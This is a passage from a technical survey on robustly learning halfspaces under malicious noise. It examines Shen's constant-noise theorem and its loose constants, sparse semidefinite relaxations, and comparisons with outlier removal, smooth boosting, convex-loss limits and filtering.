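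In high dimension the margin γ may be only a little larger than 1/√d, so the tolerated rate shrinks as d grows. Wrong labels alone do far less harm, because clean points rarely point in the same direction. When the clean points are centred near the origin, those with flipped labels have a linear sum norm of about ηn/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. Talwar proves that a constant fraction of wrong labels is then harmless, because γ is also at least of order 1/√d. Shen uses weights to get a similar effect when the adversary also chooses the points.

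### The algorithm and its guarantee for one point

The 2025 algorithm has four steps:

1. Delete every example longer than the pruning threshold.
2. Solve the weighting program once over the remaining sample, with ξ = 2η₀ and σ̄² = 2(1/d + r²), where η₀ bounds the noise rate and r bounds the distance of cluster centres from the origin.
3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over vectors of length at most 1/γ.
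4. Scale the result to length 1.

The length limit in step 3 is just large enough to include w*/γ, which has zero loss on every clean example. It also ensures that any example less than γ beyond the learned boundary still has positive loss and so still influences the learned classifier.

Call the vector from step 3 v and its scaled version ŵ. For a correctly labelled point z, let W be the total weight of the clean examples in its pancake along ŵ, and let L be the linear sum norm of the weighted dirty examples. Shen proves that if τ ≤ γ/2 and

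(γ/4) · W > L,

then ŵ classifies z correctly.

The proof supposes that ŵ gets z wrong, so ŵ·z ≤ 0, and adds up the pulls along w*:

- A clean example in the pancake has ŵ·zᵢ ≤ γ/2, and hence v·zᵢ ≤ 1/2. Its loss is positive, so it pulls with its full weight qᵢ, and contributes at least γqᵢ along w*.
- Any other clean example contributes zero or more, because w*·zᵢ is positive for all of them.
- The dirty examples together contribute at least −L.

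The total is at least γW − L, which is positive. If v is shorter than 1/γ, this is already a contradiction, because the pulls at such a minimum sum to zero.

If v has length exactly 1/γ, the pulls need not cancel, but whatever remains must point straight outwards along ŵ. Any sideways remainder would let the learner lower the loss by sliding v around the edge of the allowed ball. Since the remainder has a positive component along w*, the angle between ŵ and w* is less than 90 degrees. The proof now looks at w′, the unit vector along the part of w* that is perpendicular to ŵ. Writing α for the cosine of the angle, each clean example in the pancake satisfies

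w′·zᵢ ≥ γ(1 − α/2)/√(1 − α²) ≥ (√3/2)γ,

with the smallest value at α = 1/2. A clean example outside the pancake could pull the wrong way along w′ only if ŵ·zᵢ were greater than γ. But then v·zᵢ would be greater than 1, and the example would have no loss and no pull. The sideways total is therefore at least 0.87γW − L, which is again positive, and that is impossible.

### The main theorem

Shen's main theorem guarantees error at most ε with probability 1 − δ, for any ε below 2/3, under these conditions:

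| Condition | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| γ ≥ 16·log(2/ε)/√d | Makes pancakes of half-width γ/2 dense |
| At most 64 equally weighted log-concave components, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction | Keeps the pancake density at 1/256 or more |
| Component means of norm at most 2γ | Keeps the variance budget in proportion to γ² |
| η ≤ 2⁻³² | Lets the clean examples outpull the dirty ones |
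| n = 2¹⁷ · d · log⁴(8d/(εδ)) | Ensures valid weights and dense pancakes in the sample |

Moving from the distribution to a finite sample doubles the half-width of each pancake to 8·log(1/β)/√d and doubles the fraction of points without a dense pancake to 2β. Setting 2β = ε and requiring the half-width to be at most γ/2 gives the stated margin condition.

This margin is 48 standard deviations of a cluster for ε = 0.1 and 85 for ε = 0.01, but the gap can still be hard to see in the raw data. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the required margin is 0.48, while a typical point can lie at distance 1 from its own cluster's centre. The clusters are narrow compared with the gap only along w*, which the learner has to find. For a dataset with a fixed margin γ, the theorem guarantees errors only down to 2·exp(−γ√d/16), although Shen believes that combining the method with localization would remove the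 logarithm from the margin condition.

The condition on the means is also restrictive. Every component's mean must lie at least γ from the boundary and at most 2γ from the origin, so its direction is within 60 degrees of w* or −w*. A single distant cluster violates the condition, even if it is on the correct side of the boundary. If r is much larger than γ, the same proof still works, but the tolerated noise rate falls roughly as (γ/r)².

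The data need not have mean zero or equal variance in every direction here, so a learner can handle a boundary that misses the origin by appending a constant coordinate. Appending one failed for the method with bands. Talwar sets the coordinate equal to the bound on the means, which changes the other quantities by constant factors as long as the offset is not too large.

### Where 2⁻³² comes from

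The noise limit follows from putting two bounds into the guarantee for one point. The clean examples in a ρ-dense pancake keep a weight W of at least (ρ − 4η₀)n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives

L ≤ σ̄√ξ · n = 2√(η₀(1/d + r²)) · n.

Since r is at most 2γ and 1/√d is less than γ/17, this is about 4γ√η₀ · n. The clean examples therefore win if

(γ/4)(ρ − 4η₀) > 4γ√η₀.

The margin γ appears on both sides and cancels, so the tolerated noise rate is a constant. In ordinary training, the dirty examples' pull was ηn, which has no factor of γ to cancel, so the tolerated rate had to shrink with the margin.

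The remaining condition is roughly ρ > 16√η₀. With ρ = 1/256, this allows η₀ up to about 2⁻²⁴. Shen uses a simpler sufficient condition, 1/256 ≥ 64√η₀, and concludes that η₀ ≤ 2⁻³². But since 64 × 256 = 2¹⁴, that condition only requires η₀ ≤ 2⁻²⁸. The theorem is correct as stated, but its proof supports a noise rate 16 times higher.

Other steps are loose too. The guarantee for one point uses a factor of 1/4, although the proof gives √3/2. The density of 1/256 loses a factor of two by treating each cluster's pancakes as only half full, and another factor of two to sampling. For small ε and a larger sample, the density is close to 1/64. The table shows these changes applied one after another.

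| Calculation | Largest noise bound η₀ |
|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ (2⁻³²) |
| Last inequality of the printed proof | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (2⁻²⁸) |
| Same bounds without the rounding | 6 × 10⁻⁸ (2⁻²⁴) |
| √3/2 in place of 1/4 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pancake density close to 1/64 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two components instead of 64 | about 1% |

For 64 components, more careful bookkeeping raises the limit on the noise rate almost 50,000-fold without any new idea. After that, the number of components, k, matters most, because the density is about 1/k and the tolerated rate scales with the square of the density.

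The limit for two components cannot rise very far with these settings. Put the clean clusters at distance γ on either side of the boundary, ignore their small spread, and let the learner use the largest permitted r, which is 2γ. The variance budget is then about 8γ². At a noise rate of 12%, the adversary can place all its examples at distance 7.7γ, directly opposite the target. The mean square is

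0.88γ² + 0.12 × 59.3γ² ≈ 8γ²,

so full weight on every example is a valid answer. The dirty examples pull with strength 0.92γ per example in the sample and the clean ones with 0.88γ, so training reverses the classifier. The break-even noise rate for this attack is 1/9. For two components, the guarantee therefore fails somewhere between about 1% and 11%. Shen likewise notes that the approach cannot get close to a noise rate of 1/2.

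The sample size is similarly loose. Its factor 2¹⁷ is 2,048 times the 64 components. The pancakes need a sample of order d because they must be dense along every direction at once, as the learner chooses ŵ after seeing the data. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the supporting lemma needs about 108,000 clean examples for this, while the theorem requires about 450 billion examples in all. (Part of the difference covers the requirement that valid weights exist and the repaired count of dirty examples.)

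### Clusters without a hard margin

Gaussian clusters cannot have an exact margin, so Shen also gives a variant that puts the condition on the component means. Each mean must lie at least ζ from the boundary and between ζ and 1.5ζ from the origin, where

ζ ≥ 64·log²(d/(εδ))/√d.

The limits on the number of components, the noise rate and the sample size stay the same. The proof shows that, with high probability, every clean example in the sample lies within ζ/4 of its cluster's centre along w*. The sample then has a margin of 3ζ/4. Since 1.5ζ is twice this margin, the means also meet the condition of the main theorem.

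The required separation is much larger than necessary for the argument. For d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it is about 16,600 standard deviations. About 150 would be enough to control straying examples, even at the theorem's very large sample size, and 64 would satisfy the main theorem's margin condition.

Talwar relaxes the margin in another way, by counting clean examples that violate it as dirty. If they make up a share α of the clean data, the effective noise rate rises by about α, and so does the final error. This is reasonable when a learner can tolerate a noise rate of a few percent, but a limit of 2⁻³² allows only about one such example in four billion.

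### Can the learner simply assume a noise bound of 1/4?

At the theorem's pancake density of 1/256, the clean examples in a pancake are guaranteed to keep some weight only if η₀ is below 1/1,024. The constant input of 1/4 that Shen suggests is therefore too large to guarantee that they keep any.

The algorithm itself can also fail at this setting, even on data with no corruption. Take w* = (1, 0) and two equally likely clusters, both with a spread well below 0.2γ:

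- cluster A, centred at (1.2γ, 1.6γ), with label +1
- cluster B, centred at (−1.2γ, 1.6γ), with label −1

Both centres are 2γ from the origin and 1.2γ from the boundary, so the data meets the conditions on the margin and the means. With η₀ = 1/4, the removal budget ξ is 1/2. The solver may therefore give weight 1 to the larger cluster in the sample and weight 0 to the other. Suppose it keeps A. The vector (0.6, 0.8)/γ has the maximum permitted length and zero loss on all of A, so training may return it. But it gives B's centre the value

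(−0.6 × 1.2) + (0.8 × 1.6) = 0.56,

which is positive, so it mislabels all of B. The error is 50% with no dirty examples. A solver that maximised the total weight would avoid this outcome, but the published program accepts any valid weights.

### Why this does not contradict the limit for any learner

No learner can guarantee error ε for every distribution once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). Yet Shen's theorem allows, for example, ε = 10⁻¹² at a noise rate of 2⁻³², which is more than 200 times ε. The two results are compatible because the theorem's conditions exclude the distributions used to prove the limit.

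The limit depends on two targets that label a small region differently, where the adversary can balance true labels with false ones. Li shows that a hard margin rules out such small disagreements in a mixture of log-concave components. Each component has positive density on a convex set. If that set had points on both sides of a valid target's boundary, it would also contain the segment between them, which crosses the boundary, where the margin allows no points. Each component therefore lies entirely on one side, and every valid target gives all its points the same label.

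Two valid targets can then disagree only on whole components. With k equally weighted components, the mass they disagree on is 0, 1/k, 2/k or some other multiple of 1/k. The adversary can hide a disagreement only if its mass is at most η/(1 − η), so hiding even one component requires

1/k ≤ η/(1 − η), or η ≥ 1/(k + 1).

For 64 components, that is a noise rate of at least 1/65, or about 1.5%. At a noise rate of 2⁻³², the adversary can hide a mass of only about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far less than the smallest possible disagreement of 1/64. The earlier example of two balls, with one ninth of the clean data in the smaller ball and η = 0.1, is exactly at the threshold for nine components.

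In the variant with separated means, the clusters may have tails that cross the boundary, so two targets can also disagree on those tails. The required separation makes the tails' mass far smaller than ε, so confusing the two targets there adds almost nothing to the learner's error.

The threshold of 1/(k + 1) is also an upper limit on the noise rate that any learner can tolerate. Li's construction, with small enough balls, meets Shen's conditions on the margin and the means. So with 64 components and a noise rate of 1/65 or more, no learner can guarantee an expected error below 1/128. For two components, the corresponding noise rate is 1/3.

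This argument requires the components to have equal weights. If one component could hold only 10⁻¹² of the clean data, an adversary with a noise rate of 2⁻³² could match every example from it with a falsely labelled copy, and no learner could tell which label was right. Tolerating a constant noise rate therefore depends on every component having a substantial share of the data, so the guarantee does not cover rare kinds of examples.

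## What changes when the classifier uses only a few features?

A halfspace is s-sparse if its vector w has at most s nonzero coordinates, so the label depends on at most s of the d features. For example, w = (3, 0, 0, −1, 0) is 2-sparse. The learner knows s but not which coordinates are nonzero.

Sparsity should allow much smaller samples. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose s = 10 features from d = 10,000, but each label can at best halve the number of candidates, so about 111 labels could in principle identify the right set. That number grows with s and the logarithm of d. Shen and Zhang show that even without noise, a learner on isotropic log-concave data needs on the order of s(log(1/ε) + log(d/s)) labels. For the same s and d, with ε = 0.1, this is about 92, ignoring constants. A learner whose sample size grows only polynomially in s and log d is called attribute-efficient.

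### Why the ordinary variance condition fails

When there are fewer examples than features, even clean data exceeds the variance limit. For 2,000 clean Gaussian examples in 10,000 dimensions, the largest mean square in any direction is about 10.5, although the true value is 1 in every direction.

When d is much larger than n, no choice of weights can keep the largest eigenvalue of the weighted matrix M small. The clean points keep a total weight of at least (1 − 2ξ)n, so the eigenvalues of M add up to at least about (1 − 2ξ)d. At most n of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least about (1 − 2ξ)d/n. With ξ = 0.02 and d/n = 5, this lower bound is 4.8, so a program that limits the largest eigenvalue to 2 has no solution. Raising the limit to order d/n would make the program solvable, but the tolerable noise rate would then fall in proportion to n/d.

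The problematic directions combine thousands of features. With 99% probability, the mean square of the same 2,000 examples stays below about 1.85 simultaneously along all 10-sparse directions. Dirty examples do harm only by affecting the classifiers a learner considers, so a learner that considers only sparse classifiers can ignore the dense directions.

### Replacing a sparse vector with a matrix

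Checking every set of 10 features out of 10,000 would take 2.7 × 10³³ eigenvalue computations. A common substitute for counting nonzero coordinates is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a unit vector with at most s nonzero coordinates has an ℓ1 norm of at most √s, which is about 3.2 for s = 10. A unit vector spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates has an ℓ1 norm of 100.

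The learner could then look for the largest mean square among vectors v with length at most 1 and ℓ1 norm at most √s. This is still NP-hard, and it closely resembles sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a high-variance direction that uses few features. Although the constraints on v are convex, the learner has to maximise a convex function, which is hard in general.

Shen and Zhang get around this with a relaxation that d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced for sparse principal component analysis in 2007. Write H = vvᵀ, the matrix with entries vⱼvₖ. Then (v·x)² = xᵀHx, which is linear in H, and the limits on v give H four properties:

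- H is positive semidefinite, because wᵀHw = (v·w)² is never negative.
- Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is Σvⱼ² ≤ 1.
- The absolute values of all its entries add up to Σ|vⱼ||vₖ| = (Σ|vⱼ|)² ≤ s.
- It has rank one.

Only the last property is not convex, so the relaxation drops it. The variance condition becomes

(1/n) Σ qᵢxᵢᵀHxᵢ ≤ σ̄²

for every positive semidefinite H with trace at most 1 and entrywise ℓ1 norm at most s. Every permitted vvᵀ is among these matrices, so weights that pass the new test also control the mean square along every sparse direction. The test covers other matrices too, such as I/d, which averages the mean squares of all the features.

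The earlier matrix, with mean squares of 1.5 and a mean product of 1, failed the ordinary condition with a budget of 2 because the mean square along the diagonal was 2.5. For s = 1, the relaxed maximum is 1.5, so the same data passes. A learner restricted to 1-sparse classifiers doesn't need to check the diagonal unit vector, whose ℓ1 norm of 1.41 exceeds the limit of 1.

The test needs both limits on H. Without the ℓ1 limit, the maximum would again be the top eigenvalue. Without the trace limit, the trace could be as large as s, and the budget would have to grow by a factor of s to allow for clean data. Shen and Zhang calculate that the noise tolerance would then fall from order ε to order ε/s.

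### A semidefinite program inside the search for weights

For fixed weights, finding the worst H is itself a semidefinite program: maximise Σ MⱼₖHⱼₖ over the permitted matrices. If the maximum is within the budget, the weights pass. Otherwise, the maximising H supplies the inequality

(1/n) Σ qᵢ(xᵢᵀHxᵢ) ≤ σ̄²,

which the ellipsoid method uses in the same way as the inequality from the top eigenvector in the ordinary program.

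By duality, M passes the test exactly when it can be written as A + U, where no eigenvalue of A exceeds some a ≥ 0, no entry of U exceeds u in absolute value, and a + su ≤ σ̄². A solver can therefore search for the weights and U together in a single program.

The sparse method needs fewer examples than the ordinary test but more computation. For d = 10,000, H has about 50 million distinct entries, and one full eigenvalue decomposition takes on the order of 10¹² operations. The ordinary test can use the power method, which needs only about 2 × 10⁷ operations per multiplication for 2,000 examples. Shen and Zhang prove that the sparse method's running time is polynomial in d and leave faster algorithms as an open problem.

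### Sparse learning at a noise rate proportional to ε

Shen and Zhang use the relaxed condition within the phase-by-phase band scheme. In each phase after the first, the candidates w lie within distance r of the current vector u, and w − u has ℓ1 norm at most √(2s)·r. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two s-sparse vectors can have 2s nonzero coordinates. The limits on H become r² for the trace and 2sr² for the entrywise ℓ1 norm.

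Two other steps change. Before weighting, the learner deletes points with an abnormally large value in any single coordinate, rather than points with an abnormally large norm. After minimising the hinge loss, it keeps only the s largest coordinates of the result, sets the rest to zero and rescales the vector to length 1. This truncation raises the error by at most a constant factor and keeps the target within the ℓ1 limit in the next phase.

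For isotropic log-concave data, the learner tolerates malicious noise of order ε. It needs about s·log⁴(d/ε) labels and s²·log⁵(d)/ε examples, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If every example comes with its label, the number of labels equals the number of examples.

The s² comes from sampling error in M. For Gaussian data, the entries of M differ from their true values by at most about √(log d/n). The entries of H have absolute values adding up to at most s, so these errors can change the test value by at most about

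s · √(log d/n).

Keeping this below a constant requires n of order s²·log d. Other log-concave distributions have heavier tails, so a coordinate can reach order log d in the sample. Products of two coordinates can then reach order log² d, which raises the required n by a factor of log⁴ d, to order s²·log⁵ d. The factor 1/ε again comes from discarding examples outside the band.

The learner needs fewer labels than examples because the hinge loss depends on w·x rather than its square. The relevant ℓ1 norm is about √s instead of s, and the sampling error with m labels is about √s · √(log d/m), so m only has to grow linearly with s. The learner therefore requests labels only for a random sample of the weighted points, as the original algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues does.

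### How much the relaxation saves

Shen's 2021 analysis of the ordinary program is the natural comparison. The table uses d = 10,000, s = 10 and ε = 0.1, and omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shen 2021, all features | d/ε = 100,000 | d = 10,000 |
| Shen and Zhang, labels on request | s²/ε = 1,000 | s = 10 |
| Shen and Zhang, every example labelled | s²/ε = 1,000 | s²/ε = 1,000 |

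By this count, sparsity reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 and the number of labels by a factor of up to 1,000. The reduction in examples disappears when the classifier uses s = √d features, which is 100 here.

The proven bounds do not establish a saving at d = 10,000 because the logarithmic factors are too large. With natural logarithms, log⁵(10,000) is about 66,000, which turns 1,000 examples into 66 million. If the dense bound had no logarithmic factors, the sparse bound for s = 10 would be smaller than it only above roughly 300 million features.

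A direct calculation for Gaussian data is more encouraging. Keeping the clean mean square below a budget of 2 takes about 60,000 examples under the ordinary condition and about 4,000 under the relaxed one. Checking only the truly sparse directions would take about 1,500, but no efficient exact method is available. Most of the logarithmic factor thus comes from allowing for heavier tails and from the proof technique.

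### Does an efficient learner need s² examples?

Without a limit on computation, order s·log(d/s) examples are enough to control the sparse directions of Gaussian data, so the extra factor of s in the number of examples comes from the semidefinite relaxation. It is still unknown whether another efficient method could avoid it.

One piece of evidence comes from the planted clique problem, in which a graph is random except for a hidden group of k vertices, all connected to each other. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm when k is much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet used the conjectured hardness of this problem to argue that efficient algorithms for some versions of sparse principal component analysis need about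 s² samples. Shen and Zhang cite this result but say it is unclear whether the same limit applies to halfspaces. A halfspace learner only has to limit the dirty examples' influence, which might be easier than finding a hidden sparse direction.

Zeng and Shen cite a 2017 result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart about corrupted Gaussian data. It covers statistical-query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages. When the corrupted fraction is of order s^(−c/4), such an algorithm needs about s^(2−3c) samples unless its running time is exponential in roughly s^c. For small c, the exponent 2−3c is close to 2. Zeng and Shen take this as evidence that the s² in their own sample bound is nearly optimal, but they give no reduction from that problem to learning halfspaces, and they describe a lower bound for all efficient algorithms as an open problem.

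### Sparse learning at a constant noise rate

Zeng and Shen apply the relaxation to the setting with a margin and log-concave clusters, where one round of weighting is enough. Their learner solves the program with trace limit 1, ℓ1 limit s and σ̄² = 4(1/d + r²). It then minimises the weighted hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x/γ) over vectors w with length at most 1 and ℓ1 norm at most √s.

Their theorem guarantees error at most ε with probability 1 − δ under these conditions:

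- The margin γ is at least 8(log(1/ε) + 1)/√d.
- The clean data meets the same conditions on the number, weights, variances and means of its clusters as in Shen's 2025 theorem.
- The noise bound η₀ is at most 2⁻²⁸, or about 3.7 in a billion.
- The sample size is of order s²·log⁵(d)·log²(1/(εδ)).

The noise limit is 16 times the one in Shen's theorem but still tiny. Zeng and Shen say that more careful constants would raise it to 2⁻⁹/k² for k components, which is about 5 in ten million for 64 components and 5 in ten thousand for two.

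If s = 10 of d = 10,000 features matter, the sparse learner needs 100 examples and Shen's learner needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the sparse learner also needs (3/η₀)·log(1/δ) examples to control the number of dirty ones. At η₀ = 2⁻²⁸ and δ = 0.01, that is about 3.7 billion, however few features matter. The s² bound describes how the requirement grows with s and d, but a sample of realistic size could be enough only if the noise bound η₀ were much higher.

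### What the proof adds

The first new step handles the additional ℓ1 limit on w during training. In Shen's proof, the net pull on the learned vector ŵ may point outwards along ŵ, so the proof examines a direction perpendicular to ŵ. With the ℓ1 limit added, the net pull can have the form λ₁ẑ + λ₂ŵ, where λ₁ and λ₂ are nonnegative. Each coordinate of ẑ is the sign of the corresponding coordinate of ŵ if that coordinate is nonzero, and otherwise lies between −1 and 1.

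Zeng and Shen use the direction w′ = w* − cŵ and choose c so that the remainder has no component along w′. When both limits are active, this gives

c = (λ₁ẑ·w* + λ₂ŵ·w*)/(λ₁√s + λ₂).

This c is at most 1, because ẑ·w* is at most √s and ŵ·w* is at most 1. It is positive whenever the clean examples' pull is strong enough. The rest of the argument follows Shen's, with two changes in the constants. Clean examples in the pancake of a misclassified point now have a value of at least γ/2 along w′. The dirty examples can now contribute at most twice their linear sum norm, measured only over the permitted vectors. With this restricted norm, the guarantee for one point holds under the same condition as before.

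The second new step is to show that a small sample has dense pancakes along every permitted direction at once. Earlier proofs covered the set of directions with small balls of radius about 1/√d and checked one direction per ball. For the sparse set, this would make the sample size polynomial in d. Zeng and Shen instead group two directions together if they give nearly the same values on all the sampled differences between points. When two points come from the same cluster, each coordinate of their difference is of order log(d)/√d. The allowed error is also of order 1/√d, so the powers of d cancel. About s·log⁴ d examples are then enough for the pancakes, and the s² requirement comes from the variance condition.

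The variance bound also needs adjusting because the clusters do not have mean zero. A cluster's mean can shift any coordinate by up to r, which increases the sampling error in M to order (1/√d + r)², times logarithmic factors. The variance budget grows at the same rate, so the required sample size does not depend on r.

When noise affects only the labels, Zeng and Shen drop the weights and still tolerate a constant noise rate. The sample size in their theorem for this case is of order s·log⁴(d/(εδ)), but the proof uses the variance bound that requires s²·log⁵ d examples, which is also the number the algorithm draws.

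Their lower bound for clean data has a more serious problem. They claim that learning needs order s(log(1/ε) + log(d/s)) examples for any margin up to 1/2. They prove this by counting halfspaces that cut through the clean data, but a learner that knows the target has a margin can rule these out. The bound also conflicts with a classical result for the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects w after each mistake. On clean points of length at most R, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, whatever s and d are. With a constant margin, the number of clean examples it needs therefore does not grow with s. Sparsity can reduce the sample size substantially only when the margin is small, close to the 1/√d scale that Shen identifies as the interesting case.

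## How do other defences against malicious examples compare?

### Deleting points along principal components

The weighting program grew out of a method that deletes outliers outright. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, designed it to catch dirty examples that all pull in roughly the same direction. For clean points spread uniformly over the unit sphere, the learner works as follows:

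1. Draw m examples.
2. Find the unit vector w with the largest Σ(w·xᵢ)², the first principal component. If this sum is below 10m·log(m)/d, go to step 4.
3. Delete every example with (w·x)² of at least 10·log(m)/d and return to step 2.
4. Output the average of yx over the remaining examples.

These thresholds are loose because the mean square of the clean examples is only 1/d in each direction. With d = 10,000 and a billion examples, step 3 deletes points more than about 14 standard deviations out, measured on the clean examples. By the paper's bounds, each round deletes at least 8.3 million dirty examples and at most 1.2 million clean ones, so at a noise rate of 10% the loop ends within 12 rounds.

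The learner tolerates a noise rate η of order ε²/log(d/ε). Here ε is squared because of the same Cauchy–Schwarz step used to analyse the weighting program. The surviving dirty examples can shift the average by order √(η·log(m)/d), while the clean examples give it a component of order 1/√d along the target. The ratio of these, √(η·log m), determines the angle between the average and the target, and hence the error.

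An earlier method by Kalai and colleagues, which removes pairs of examples that lie too close together, tolerated a noise rate of about ε/(d·log(d/ε))^(1/4). That rate falls much faster than the 2009 rate as the dimension d grows, but ignoring constants, it remains higher until d reaches roughly 90 million when ε = 0.1.

Averaging alone is not enough for general log-concave data, because even without noise the average of yx need not point along the target. After outlier removal, averaging does slightly better than guessing, and Klivans and colleagues amplify this advantage by boosting. Boosting can multiply the share of malicious examples by up to 1/ε, which lowers the tolerable noise rate to order ε³/log(d/ε). (Shen quotes this rate with the logarithm squared.) Localization later removed both extra factors of ε.

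### Capping the weight of every example

Boosting turns a weak learner, which only has to do slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. It runs the weak learner many times on the sample, each time giving more weight to examples misclassified in earlier rounds, and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. A mislabelled example tends to keep counting as misclassified, so AdaBoost, the standard algorithm, can put more and more weight on it.

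Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, caps the weight of each example so that boosting cannot put too much weight on dirty ones. Suppose 1% of the sample is dirty and the weak learner can cope with 10%. If no example ever gets more than ten times its original share of the weight, dirty examples never hold more than 10% of the total. A cap of twenty times could let them reach 20%, which is more than the weak learner can cope with.

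SmoothBoost starts every example at weight 1 and never raises it above that. It lowers an example's weight only after the rounds so far have, on balance, classified that example correctly by more than a small required amount. It stops when the average weight falls below κ, the error rate the user will accept. Until then, no example holds more than 1/κ times its original share of the total weight.

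The stopping rule also guarantees that the final vote misclassifies less than a fraction κ of the sample, because every misclassified example still has weight 1 and the algorithm stops when the average weight is below κ. For κ = 0.05 and a weak learner that beats guessing by 10 percentage points, the algorithm needs at most about 4,200 rounds.

If the data lies in the unit ball and has margin γ, a simple weak learner has an advantage of order γ over random guessing, regardless of the distribution's shape. The method works as long as the amplified share of corrupted examples, η/ε, stays below that advantage, so it tolerates a noise rate η of order εγ.

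SmoothBoost and the semidefinite program both keep each weight between 0 and 1 and the total weight at or above a minimum, which is κn for SmoothBoost and (1 − ξ)n for the program. But SmoothBoost sets its weights by how well it has classified each example, while the program uses only the points' positions.

*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) raises the tolerance to order εγ√log(1/γ) with a weak learner that proposes classifiers without looking at the data. The learner draws k random halfspaces and takes their majority vote. If a random vector lies within 90 degrees of the target, its halfspace classifies any given clean point correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/π. All k vectors lie within 90 degrees of the target with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the vote is then more accurate than guessing by order γ√k. When k is about log(1/γ), the learner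 finds a good vote after a number of tries polynomial in 1/γ, and recognises it by testing each candidate on the data.

The improvement is a factor of √log(1/γ), which is only 2.1 at γ = 0.01 and 3.7 at γ = 10⁻⁶. The final classifier is also a weighted vote over many halfspaces, and Long and Servedio leave open whether a learner that outputs a single halfspace can do as well.

### The limit on convex losses

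Long and Servedio also prove that a learner that only minimises a convex loss cannot tolerate a malicious noise rate above order εγ. Their theorem covers every differentiable convex loss that never increases with y w·x and has a negative slope at zero, with or without a standard penalty on the size of w. For any ε and γ up to 1/8, they construct data with margin γ on which such a learner almost always misses its target error when the noise rate is 16εγ.

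Take ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, so η = 8%. The target is (0.995, 0.1). All clean examples are labelled +1, and 10% are at about (0.1, 0) and 90% at (0, 1). The adversary places half its examples at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), all labelled −1.

In a sample of 1,000, about 92 clean examples lie at (0.1, 0) and 40 dirty ones at (1, 0). When the first coordinate of w is zero, w·x = 0 for all of these examples, so the loss has the same slope on each. Each group's pull on that coordinate is then proportional to its number of examples times their distance from the origin, which is 9.2 for the clean examples and 40 for the dirty ones. The minimum therefore has a negative first coordinate, and the classifier mislabels the clean points at (0.1, 0). Its error is 10%, twice the target. Another convex loss would scale both pulls by the same factor, so the first coordinate would still be negative. The theorem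 does not strictly cover the hinge loss, which has a corner, but the same calculation applies because the corner is not at zero.

Weights alone do not prevent the bad classifier here. The clean data has a mean square of about 0.83 along the second axis, so the variance budget must be at least about that large. Along the first axis, the mean square is only 0.04 even with the dirty examples at full weight. A budget of 0.9 therefore lets every example keep weight 1, and minimising the weighted hinge loss gives the same classifier as before.

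Shen's constant noise rate is consistent with this because the theorem excludes such data. It requires at most 64 clusters with equal shares, but the cluster at (0.1, 0) has share 2ε, which shrinks with the target error. It also requires every cluster's centre to lie within 2γ of the origin, but (0, 1) is 10γ away.

The limit loses its factor of ε when the clusters have substantial shares, even with ordinary hinge-loss training. The weights can also remove the factor of γ if the cluster centres are close to the origin.

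### Filtering and the program on the same data

Filtering repeats a cheap variance test until the data passes. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use a randomised deletion rule, which takes this form when variance is measured around the origin:

1. Find the direction v with the largest mean square. If this is within the budget, stop.
2. Give each point the score (v·x)².
3. Draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and the largest score, delete every point that scores at least that much, and return to step 1.

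The filter deletes each point with probability proportional to its score. On average, it therefore deletes more dirty points than clean ones whenever the dirty points contribute more than half of the mean square along v.

In the earlier example, 90 clean points lie on a circle of radius √2, ten points are planted at (10, 0), and the variance budget is 2. In the first round, v is (1, 0) and the mean square is 10.9. The planted points each have the maximum score, 100, so the filter always deletes them. Clean points score at most 2, so the filter has a 98% chance of deleting none of them, and it deletes 0.9 of them on average. The remaining data has a mean square of about 1 in every direction, which is within the budget, so the filter stops.

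The semidefinite program removes the planted points less completely on this data, because it can leave them with a combined weight of about 1.1, but training succeeds with either method.

The program does better than the filter when the budget is tight. Suppose the budget is 1, and the adversary puts its ten points on the circle at (√2, 0). The mean square along the first axis is 1.1, which exceeds the budget, so the filter acts. The largest score is 2, and clean points supply most of the total score. One round deletes all ten planted points but also about 45 clean ones on average. With ξ = 0.1, the program can remove at most 10 units of weight. A filter therefore needs a budget of about twice the clean mean square, while the program can work with any budget that the clean data meets.

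In return, the filter doesn't need a removal budget. It returns a subset of the examples that ordinary training code can use directly, though the subset can differ from run to run. The semidefinite program returns fractional weights, and it needs both ξ and σ̄² unless the learner changes it to maximise the total weight.

Both methods are instant on 100 points. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, a filter takes about 10⁸ operations, even if it needs a separate round for every direction, while an interior-point solver takes about 10¹⁴. Shen's 2023 procedure narrows this difference because it is a filter that scores many directions at once and returns nearly valid weights.

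Some recent theory still uses outright deletion. The outlier-removal step in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) deletes at most a fraction 4η of the sample, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then helps bound the training loss on the remaining points. Li also cites a 2025 filtering algorithm by Klivans, Stavropoulos, Tian and Vasilyan that reaches error 2η + ε on Gaussian data without a margin. That error bound never falls below 2η, whereas Shen's guarantee allows any target error if the noise rate is small enough and the margin is large enough.

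### Pruning by clusters

Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, sort the data into clusters before training. Their classifier has one vector for each of k classes and assigns a point to the class whose vector has the largest inner product with it. For k = 2, this is an ordinary halfspace. The learner has three stages:

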